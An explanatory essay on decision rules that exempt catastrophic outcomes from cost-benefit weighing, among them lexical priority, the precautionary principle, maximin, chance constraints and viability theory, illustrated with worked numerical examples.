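# Placing catastrophic outcomes outside cost-benefit trade-offs: the decision rules, the arguments and the objections

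## What does it mean to put a catastrophe outside the trade-offs?

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up the gains and losses each option would bring and choosing the option with the best balance. Every outcome gets a finite weight, so a large enough gain can justify some risk of any loss, even the loss of a city or a species. Some decision rules treat certain outcomes as too bad to weigh against ordinary gains. They either rank avoiding these outcomes above every other aim or make it a condition that any plan must meet. A catastrophe, in this sense, is any outcome that a given rule exempts from the weighing, and two rules may set the threshold at different levels of badness.

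Governments rely on cost-benefit analysis for many of their decisions. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, measures a proposal by its social value, which includes "all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing", from prosperity and health to security and the climate. Lisa Robinson of Harvard notes that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The executive order that requires this also encourages agencies to ensure that a rule's benefits justify its costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*.

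### Expected utility and its axioms

Most policies have uncertain results, and expected utility theory is the standard account of how to compare such options. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to whoever is choosing. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Utilities come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The utility scale runs from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

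In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when this procedure works. A person's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if, and only if, they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
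- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when a gamble mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some other outcome C.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Philosophers have disputed all four axioms. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, such as teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais challenged independence with a pair of lottery choices in which many people break the axiom without seeming irrational. A well-known practical defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences will pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with what they had at the start, less the money.

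Continuity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, implies that a catastrophe is only finitely bad. Take three outcomes: death, an ordinary day, and an ordinary day with an extra $10. The axiom requires some probability p, greater than zero, at which a person is indifferent between the ordinary day and a gamble that brings death with probability p and the $10 otherwise. Give the ordinary day a utility of 0, the day with the $10 a utility of g, and death a utility of −L. Indifference means that (1 − p)g = pL, so L = g(1 − p)/p, which is finite because p is not zero. A person who would accept a risk of death of at most one in a million for the $10 therefore treats death as about a million times as bad as the $10 is good. According to Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, continuity is what makes a single number sufficient to measure utility. Without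 it, the other three axioms still yield a form of expected utility, but with several numbers ranked in order of priority.

Many people deny that any such p exists. They say they would refuse any risk of a huge loss for a tiny gain, a standard objection to continuity that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, say appears in practically every textbook of decision theory. The standard reply, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car might kill them on the way. This is a good reply to anyone who claims never to take such gambles, but a weaker defence of the continuity axiom, because people can take a risk that it would also be rational to refuse.

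An example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss, makes the disagreement harder to settle. It uses a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to zero one dollar at a time. At every income in the series, a small risk of losing one dollar seems worth taking for a good enough chance of gaining one. Yet to a well-off person, no chance of gaining one dollar, however high, may seem worth any risk of losing everything, even though that loss is made up of one-dollar losses.

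### Three options

A small example shows how much a decision depends on the choice of rule. An agency must choose one of three options. Each has a gain g and a nonzero probability p of a catastrophe with loss L, measured in the same units as the gain, so its expected value is g − pL.

| Option | Gain g | Probability p | Value if L = 100,000 | Value if L = 10 million | Value if L = 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
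| A | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 90 | −1,900 |
| B | 150 | 1 in 10,000 | 140 | −850 | −199,850 |
| C | 0 | 9 in 10,000,000 | −0.09 | −9 | −1,800 |

Option B offers 50 more than A and adds 99 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. The extra gain is worth the extra risk as long as L is below 50 ÷ 0.000099, or about 505,000. A is best between that figure and 1 billion. Above 1 billion, C is best, because lowering the probability by one in ten million is then worth giving up A's gain of 100.

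There are several ways to take the catastrophe out of this sum:

- Make L infinite, so that any option with any chance of catastrophe is infinitely bad.
- Give safety lexical priority, an ordering in which the first criterion decides and the second matters only when the first is tied: compare the options on p, and look at g only where p is equal.
- Impose a constraint, for instance by striking out every option whose p exceeds a fixed limit (a chance constraint) and then taking the largest gain among those that remain.
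- Rank each option by its worst possible outcome, regardless of how likely that outcome is.

If L is 100,000, B has the highest expected utility. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on p rules out B and leaves A as the better of the other two. Lexical priority selects C, because C has the lowest p. If L is infinite, all three options are infinitely bad, so none is better than another. Comparing worst cases doesn't separate them either, unless the agency keeps its gain even when the catastrophe happens. In that case, the option with the least bad worst case is B, the riskiest of the three.

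An agency that sets L at 100,000 and still chooses C gives up a gain of 100 to avoid an expected loss of 0.01. Exempting a catastrophe from trade-offs is different from giving it a very large L, though a defender of C might argue that 100,000 was far too low. An analyst who set L at 2 billion would also choose C, but would switch back to A once A's gain rose above 200. Under lexical priority, no increase in A's gain would change the choice. The limit on p, by contrast, rules out B however large its gain, and treats A as though it carried no risk.

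### Catastrophic and irreversible

Treaties and statutes tend to mention catastrophic and irreversible harm together. The two are distinct, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a separate principle for each in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he advised regulators to pay for the option of preventing the harm later. For possible catastrophes, he advised them to take special precautions against the worst case.

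A harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but calls for no special policy. A rule might well also class a reversible harm as a catastrophe, such as a depression that halves a country's income for five years before the economy recovers.

Irreversibility is the harder of the two ideas to define. Time runs one way, so any loss is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough; Sunstein gives the example of an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work. Under a looser description, irreversibility is a matter of cost, since people can restore a felled forest if they spend enough. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. Scientists are often no more precise than lawmakers. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024),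 in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. Some of the articles used "irreversible" in a relative sense, for changes that would outlast some human timescale, while others used it in a categorical sense, for changes that can never be reversed, such as extinction.

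Ruin is a loss after which the decision-maker or system cannot continue or recover, so it is irreversible in the categorical sense. Whether it is also a catastrophe depends on whose ruin it is and who is deciding. Bankruptcy may end a corner shop, and its owner may have good reason to do almost anything to avoid it, but no one expects a national government to exempt a shop's failure from its cost-benefit analysis.

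### The precautionary principle

The best-known attempt to give such harms special treatment in public policy is the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective action against serious harm before the science is certain. The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). For "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

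The Rio wording is a modest requirement, because it only rules out lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay, and the word "cost-effective" still allows decision-makers to weigh the cost of the measures. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the wording a truism from the theoretical point of view, because no reasonable decision rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures against serious harm. The sum g − pL already meets the requirement, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm counts against option B even though nobody is certain that anything will go wrong.

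Later versions are stricter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the Rio text with a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under the Wingspread statement, precautionary measures "should be taken" in response to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. The statement drops Rio's requirement that measures be cost-effective.

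Philosophers disagree about what kind of principle this is. Some read it as a rule of evidence, under which evidence of serious harm counts for more than equally good evidence of safety when deciding what to believe. This idea has roots in the German philosopher Hans Jonas's "heuristic of fear". Critics object that habitually discounting evidence on one side will distort beliefs in the long run. Defenders answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that regulators have a different job from scientists and may use different standards of proof. A rule of evidence can change a decision without exempting anything from the trade-offs. If caution led the agency to multiply every p in the example by ten, with L still at 100,000, B would fall from 140 to 50, and ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic would favor A, at 99.

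Others read the principle as a procedural rule about how to reach a decision. The Wingspread statement's burden of proof is procedural, and so is its demand for an open process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing. Such a rule might require the backers of B to show that its risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, but it does not settle whether that risk is acceptable.

The principle competes directly with expected utility only when it is used as a decision rule. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has only a 1 in 100 chance of yielding 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet certain conditions, which the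 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, and the threats must be realistic. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the decision-makers must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. Gardiner's version would not apply to options A, B and C, because the agency knows their probabilities.

Another candidate drops the continuity axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches argued in 2021 for a precautionary rule on which some climate catastrophes are so bad that no social gain justifies a policy that might cause them, however low the probability. Without qualification, such a rule lets the smallest increase in risk outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson observes that most defenders of the precautionary principle as a decision rule are unwilling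 to go that far and accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. To allow these trade-offs, the rule would seem to need an exception, which might let decision-makers ignore very small differences in risk or accept any risk below some threshold. With a threshold above one in a million, the agency could choose option A and its gain of 100. If it could instead ignore a difference of one in ten million, A would again beat C.

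## How can avoiding catastrophe rank above every other gain?

The simplest way to rank avoiding a catastrophe above every other gain is to treat the catastrophe as infinitely bad. *How to Model Lexical Priority*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, shows how a common moral belief leads to this approach. Many people think it wrong to take an innocent life to prevent mild headaches, however many headaches there would be. If each headache subtracts the same amount of utility, enough headaches will outweigh any finite loss assigned to a death, so the loss assigned to a death must be infinite.

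The analyst could avoid infinity by letting each further headache count for less. If the first subtracts 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a death that subtracts 2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that this values some people's well-being less than others', since the thousandth sufferer's headache hurts as much as the first's.

### Why an infinite loss fails

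Expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, and any positive fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Smith's example is a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would each cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. If the medicines are otherwise equal, the doctor should obviously give the third. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does leaving the patient to die.

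A rule that permits any option with the highest expected utility therefore permits all four. Smith, following the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, calls this defect the problem of permissiveness. The same defect makes options A, B and C tie when L is infinite, even though B is about a hundred times as dangerous as A or C. It also makes one death as bad as two.

Treating catastrophe as an infinite loss gives a sensible ranking when one option carries no risk of it, because that option then beats every other. But if every option carries some risk, all of them have an infinite expected loss, so the agency has no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one.

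### Utilities with more than one number

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what follows from dropping the continuity axiom and keeping the other three. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the result, a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can give every outcome a list of numbers, all of the same length, such that the person always prefers the gamble whose average list comes higher in dictionary order. Dictionary order compares the first entries, then the second if the first are equal, and so on. Lists with a single entry are ordinary utilities.

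Smith represents a death by the list (−1, 0) and a headache by (0, −1). A million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks above (−1, 0) because its first entry is higher. The three medicines now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), against (−1, 0) for no treatment, so the doctor should give the third. Two deaths score (−2, 0), which is worse than one death.

No single score can reproduce the ranking that such a list gives. Suppose a score put all pairs of real numbers in dictionary order. For each first entry, the pair ending in 0 would score lower than the pair ending in 1, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different first entries could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. That is impossible, because the fractions can be counted off one by one and the real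 numbers cannot.

The lists also set no exchange rate between their entries. An analyst can add any multiple of the first entry to the second in every list without changing any preference, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. A death can thus be (−1, 0) or (−1, −1,000,000) with the same result. The lists therefore don't establish how many headaches a death is worth, or even that it is worth infinitely many. On Smith's interpretation, headaches become morally important only once people have taken proper precautions against loss of life.

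What counts as a proper precaution is a further question. As they stand, the lists forbid a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone. Michael Huemer and other philosophers count results like this against lexical priority.

### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the lists need or what each entry measures. Shakerinava and colleagues found a condition under which there are exactly two. They single out one outcome as critically unsafe (here, the catastrophe) and assume an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, if gambles X and Y both carry no chance of catastrophe, adding any chance of it to X, however small, makes X worse than Y.

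The axiom contradicts continuity, as the earlier example of death, an ordinary day and a day with an extra $10 makes clear:

1. The day with the $10 is better than the ordinary day, which is better than death.
2. Continuity therefore requires some probability of death at which a gamble between the $10 day and death is exactly as good as the ordinary day.
3. If that probability is above zero, Safety First makes the gamble worse than the ordinary day.
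4. If it is zero, the gamble is simply the day with the $10, which is better than the ordinary day.
5. No probability makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

Safety First applies directly only to a choice between a risky gamble and a safe one, but the independence axiom extends it to choices where every option is risky. Option C has a 9 in 10 million chance of catastrophe and option A has a 10 in 10 million chance. Both include a 9 in 10 million chance of the same outcome, so under independence the agency can ignore that part and compare the rest. The rest of C is certain to be safe, while the rest of A carries a risk of about 1 in 10 million, so C is better by Safety First. The same argument works for any two options with different probabilities of catastrophe.

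The resulting utility has two parts: the probability of safety and the expected utility given that the catastrophe does not happen. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate it with a gamble that has a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of an outcome x and a 1/6 chance of an outcome y. Its probability of safety is 2/3, and given safety, x has a probability of 3/4 and y of 1/4. Any gamble with a probability of safety above 2/3 beats it, whatever x and y are worth. If another gamble is exactly as safe, the better one is the one with the higher expected utility given safety, which for this gamble is 3/4 of the utility of x plus 1/4 of the utility of y.

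The same paper extends the theory to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future. It multiplies a reward collected today by the probability that no catastrophe follows, so rewards collected on the way to a catastrophe count for nothing. In one example, an agent moves across a map where leaving certain places carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting point, the best plan is to give up a large reward and take a safer route. From another, both routes are equally safe, so the best plan is to collect the reward. If future rewards are suitably discounted, a single plan is best from every starting point and never needs to randomise. This is not always true when safety is a constraint.

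These theorems show that someone who refuses to trade against catastrophe can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, which is a good answer to the charge that such a person must be incoherent. But they give no reason to adopt the Safety First axiom, because it already assumes that no gain justifies leaving a safe option for a risky one. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexical objectives only for goals that cannot be traded off, and they concede that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

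### A lexical precautionary principle

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches built their 2021 version of the precautionary principle on the same mathematics, and Daniel Steel and Bartha developed it further in 2023. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) gives a full account of the model. Every outcome has two utilities. The first, u1, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The second, u2, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest expected u1 and uses expected u2 only to break ties.

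Since u1 is either −1 or 0, its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. If u2 measures only the gain, the three options score as follows.

| Option | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.000001 | 100 |
| B | −0.0001 | 150 |
| C | −0.0000009 | 0 |

C wins. Suppose new evidence raised C's risk from 9 in 10 million to 10 in 10 million. C would then tie with A on u1, and A would win because its gain is larger. At 11 in 10 million, A would win because its risk is lower. The gains therefore affect the choice between A and C only if C's risk is exactly 10 in 10 million.

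The model doesn't require L, the size of the catastrophic loss, which is often the most disputed number in the calculation. It doesn't always require exact probabilities either. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne report that Bartha and DesRoches give examples in which any probability of catastrophe above zero is enough to determine the recommendation, and show how to extend the model to imprecise probabilities. This helps an agency that knows one plan is safe and suspects that another is not. It helps much less with A and C, where the agency would have to distinguish a risk of 10 in 10 million from one of 9 in 10 million before it could decide.

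If no possible outcome is a catastrophe, u1 is always 0 and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. Whether the rule differs from expected utility therefore depends on the harm threshold, the level of badness above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Stefánsson objects that a precise threshold would give enormous importance to a trivial difference in harm.

#### More than one kind of catastrophe

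A decision may also involve two harms that people regard as catastrophic. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne discuss the example of blood donation. Health authorities have long excluded men who have sex with men, arguing that HIV is more common in this group and that tests cannot detect an infection in its first ten days or so. Opponents regard the exclusion as discrimination based on sexual orientation.

The paper adds a third utility for the harm of discrimination and describes several people who rank the harms differently. Anna puts HIV transmission first, so she supports the exclusion if accepting the donors creates any chance of infection. Bob puts discrimination first and would accept the donors whatever the chance of infection. Carmen puts both harms on one scale, with transmission at −1 and discrimination at −α. She would accept the donors if the probability of infection is below α and exclude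 them if it is above.

Only one aim can come first in a lexical ordering. Anna may consider discrimination a catastrophe, but because she ranks avoiding infection first, discrimination can affect her decision only when the options carry exactly the same chance of infection. Carmen avoids this by setting a rate at which she trades one catastrophe against the other, while still ranking both above ordinary gains. Someone who thinks that several harms are too bad to trade against convenience or money may therefore still have to trade them against each other.

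#### The pragmatic defence

Bartha and DesRoches describe two situations in which a decision-maker could reasonably use the lexical model, without insisting that avoiding catastrophe really does outrank every other gain. In the first, the stakes are high, but the utilities and probabilities are too uncertain to show whether continuity holds or to support a standard calculation. In the second, the decision-maker's preferences behave as if they were lexical for all realistic gains and probabilities. Steel and Bartha add that a lexical model may be a good enough approximation, and may lead to better results in practice than a model that requires precise probabilities.

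The lexical rule ranks options exactly as expected utility does when L, the loss from a catastrophe, is large enough. Suppose the gains of the available options never differ by more than G, and their probabilities of catastrophe, when unequal, always differ by at least δ. Choosing the safer of two options then avoids an expected loss of at least δL and gives up at most G. If L is greater than G/δ, expected utility always ranks the safer option higher, as the lexical rule does. For options A, B and C, G is 150 and δ is 1 in 10 million, so any L above 1.5 billion produces the lexical ranking. An agency confident that L exceeded that figure could use the lexical rule without settling whether L was 2 billion or 200 billion.

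But this exemption lasts only as long as G stays small and δ stays large, so it seems to me the wrong form for anyone who wants a permanent one.

If the options became so safe that their probabilities of catastrophe differed by only 1 in 10 billion, L would have to exceed 1.5 trillion to guarantee the same choices. The defence supports the lexical rule as a convenient substitute for a very high but finite value of L. An agency that relied on this defence would have to return to the ordinary calculation if a large enough gain became available.

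### Ranking by the worst outcome

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, without using probabilities. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls imagined people using it to choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. The economist John Harsanyi attacked the rule in a review of the book, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane the next day. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Someone following maximin would therefore stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street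 or drive over a bridge.

Harsanyi argues that maximin goes wrong here because it violates continuity. He thinks it is irrational to let a very unlikely misfortune control a decision however low its probability. Lexical priority for survival has the same problem, and would also keep the New Yorker at home. The two rules differ once we drop Harsanyi's simplifying assumption that nobody who stays in New York will die in the near future. Death is then the worst outcome in both cities, so maximin ranks them equally. One could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, much as Rawls compared societies by their second-worst-off members when the worst-off fared equally well. That would favour Chicago even if half of all planes crashed, whereas lexical priority would still compare the chances of death.

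Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he took from Rawls. His version doesn't apply to this example because two of the conditions aren't met. Reliable probabilities of a crash are available, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job than the one maximin guarantees.

Harsanyi's second argument is harder to answer. He accepts that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where it recommends options whose expected utility is as high, or nearly as high, as any other's. Gardiner's everyday example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is buying insurance. Expected utility can recommend insurance too, because losing a house may hurt far more than paying many years of premiums, so the example does not show that anyone needs maximin. A defender of maximin can reply that expected utility cannot guide a choice when probabilities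 are missing. Harsanyi belonged to the Bayesian school, which applies expected utility even under uncertainty, so the dispute depends on whether a decision-maker can always form probabilities worth acting on.

Two of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are especially important. The first is that decision-makers care little about further gains, which Jonathan Aldred interprets to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the conditions already exempt these outcomes from trade-offs, and maximin only applies the exemption. The second condition, that threats be realistic, keeps the rule from applying to every imaginable disaster. Jeroen Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including Henry Shue, who calls his the "anti-paranoia requirement". It is not obvious how to judge whether a threat is realistic without some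 idea of its probability. David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, suggests looking for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as that it fits with other knowledge or resembles past cases.

Gardiner argues that the restricted rule fits our judgements about central cases such as climate change, where people disagree about whether its conditions hold rather than about the rule itself. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, disputes this and argues that a set of precautionary practices from navigation fits those judgements better.

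Maximin does not always favour protective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst result of treatment is both losses, or −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. A rival rule compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, and selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Treatment could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so this rule favours treatment. Advocates of precaution have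 defended both rules.

### Sensitivity to rare events

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a ranking that includes catastrophes in the calculation but gives extreme, rare events a weight that does not shrink with their probability. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) begins by objecting that expected utility is "insensitive" to events of small probability. This means that if one option is better than another, there is some probability ε greater than zero such that changing the outcomes of both options in any way, on events less likely than ε, leaves their order the same.

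The proof relies on utilities having upper and lower limits. Suppose they all lie between −100,000 and 100,000, and option A is better than option C by about 100. Changing what happens in an event of probability ε can move each option's expected utility by at most 200,000ε, so it can change the difference between them by at most 400,000ε. If the event is less likely than about 1 in 4,000, the change cannot make C better than A.

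"Insensitive" is a strong word for this property, because ε depends on the two options. If A were better than C by only 0.01, an event with a probability of 1 in a million might reverse the order, but one with a probability of 1 in 100 million still could not. Expected utility weights every event in proportion to its probability. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) proves that, for bounded utilities, a ranking is insensitive to rare events if and only if it satisfies an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity.

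Chichilnisky proposes three axioms for ranking risky options. The ranking must be linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent ones. Every ranking that satisfies all three is a weighted average, with positive weights, of expected utility and a second term that depends only on what happens at the extremes. Changing the outcomes within any limited range of states doesn't affect this second term.

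Suppose there is an infinite sequence of possible climate states, each half as likely as the one before. A cautious policy has a utility of 0.85 in every state. A risky policy has a utility of 1 in the first 20 states and −1 in all the rest, which together have a probability of about 1 in a million. The risky policy has the higher expected utility, at almost 1. But if expected utility has a weight of 0.9 and the extreme term a weight of 0.1, the cautious policy still scores 0.85, while the risky one scores about 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and so ranks lower. The risky policy would still score about 0.8 if the bad states began after the fortieth, with a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

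This is not lexical priority, because the extreme states have a fixed share of the total and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. In the example, the risky policy would rank higher if the cautious one had a utility of only 0.7.

The theory also requires infinitely many states, with ever smaller probabilities. If there are only finitely many, each with a positive probability, no ranking can satisfy the second axiom, because when ε is smaller than the lowest of these probabilities, there is no event rare enough to change. Chichilnisky's theorem therefore cannot be used to rank options A, B and C as they stand, because they involve a single catastrophe that either happens or does not.

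Chichilnisky offers two pieces of evidence that expected utility undervalues catastrophes. The first is a calculation that losing all irrigation water and agricultural produce in the United States would reduce the country's gross domestic product by at most 2.5%. That is a good reason to doubt gross domestic product as a measure of the loss, but it is irrelevant to how a decision rule treats small probabilities. The second is a version of Allais's lottery choices. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Expected utility cannot accommodate both choices, because the second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option. Chichilnisky accounts for them by giving extra weight to the 1% chance of nothing.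 This may well describe how people choose, but the axioms concern events with vanishingly small probabilities, far below 1%.

Chichilnisky gives the example of an electricity company that wants to maximize its average power supply while keeping the probability of a catastrophic blackout low. To combine the two aims, the company has to decide how much expected output to give up for a given reduction in that probability. If it subtracts a fixed k times the probability of a blackout from expected output, it is calculating g − pL again, with k in place of L.

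## What changes when survival is a constraint?

The electricity company could limit the chance of a blackout in any year to, say, 1 in 1,000, instead of subtracting a penalty for blackouts. It would then maximise output among the plans that stay within the limit. Such rules keep the ordinary objective but apply it to fewer plans.

### Limits on the probability of ruin

In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first criterion for investors. The investor names a minimum acceptable return, R_min, and picks the portfolio whose return R is least likely to fall short of it:

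minimise Pr(R < R_min)

If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a shortfall depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the average return and the minimum. The investor can then simply maximise the safety-first ratio, where E[R] is the average return and σ its standard deviation:

(E[R] − R_min) / σ

Suppose the minimum is −1%. A portfolio with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 4% has a ratio of 1.5 and a 6.7% chance of a shortfall. A second portfolio with an average return of 9% and a standard deviation of 8% has a ratio of 1.25 and a 10.6% chance of a shortfall. Roy's investor chooses the first portfolio.

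Safety is this criterion's only objective, so a higher average return helps only by moving the portfolio further from the minimum. Among options A, B and C, the criterion selects C, as lexical priority does.

Chance-constrained programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, makes the return the objective again and limits the chance of a shortfall to α:

maximise E[R], subject to Pr(R < R_min) ≤ α

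With α at 10%, only the 5% portfolio qualifies. With α at 11%, both qualify, and the investor switches to the 9% portfolio.

The usual reason for limiting the probability of a bad outcome instead of forbidding it, given in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), is that in many applications no solution excludes undesirable behaviour with certainty. The paper also points out a weakness of the method, which is that the user must know the relevant probability distribution. One variant requires the limit to hold for every distribution in a set of candidates. If engineers could say only that option A's risk lay between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 50,000, this variant would reject A under a limit of 1 in 100,000.

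A Markov decision process extends these ideas to a series of choices. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to the reward r at each step t and limits the expected total cost to a budget d. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

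maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Suppose ruin is an absorbing state, and the cost is 1 on entering it and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of ever reaching ruin, so the budget is a limit on that probability, or a chance constraint.

### States from which failure is still avoidable

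A system can be within all its limits today and still be certain to breach one later. Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, is used to find the states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. This set of states is called the viability kernel.

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish. A village needs to catch at least 10 tonnes a year, and the remaining stock grows by 25% before the next season. If the stock is x tonnes and the village catches the minimum, next year's stock is 1.25(x − 10). This is at least x when x is 50 or more, so the viability kernel runs from 50 to 100 tonnes.

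At 45 tonnes nothing seems wrong, because the village can still catch its 10 tonnes. But the stock falls to 43.75 tonnes the next year and 42.2 the year after, and the decline speeds up. After ten years only 3.4 tonnes remain, and no choice of catches could have prevented the failure. At 60 tonnes, the village can safely take up to 20, because the remaining 40 will grow back to 50. Within that limit it can pursue any objective, such as the highest income.

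The kernel shrinks if growth is uncertain. If a bad year could bring growth of only 20%, the village would need at least 60 tonnes to be sure of lasting. If a bad year could bring no growth, a long enough run of bad years would exhaust any stock, so the kernel would be empty. The village would then have to settle for a limit on the probability of failure.

### The price of a limit

An agency that sets a limit may believe that it has refused to trade safety against gains. The standard method for solving constrained problems casts doubt on this. To maximise a gain g while keeping the probability of catastrophe p at or below α, an analyst forms the Lagrangian, which charges a price λ for each unit of risk above the limit:

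g − λ(p − α) = g − λp + λα

The last term is the same for every option, so the Lagrangian ranks options by g − λp. This is the cost-benefit sum g − pL with λ in place of L.

The right λ is the constraint's shadow price, the gain given up per unit of tightening. Suppose an agency can choose any risk p of catastrophe and gains 100,000√p. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, it gains about 316. The slope of the gain curve there is 50,000/√p, or about 15.8 million. An agency with no limit that counted the catastrophe as a loss of 15.8 million would choose the same risk. Tightening the limit to 1 in a million raises the shadow price to 50 million.

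If A, B and C are the only options, the price is less definite. The agency would choose A with a limit of 1 in 100,000 or with any L between about 505,000 and 1 billion. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell whether the agency had used a limit or a price.

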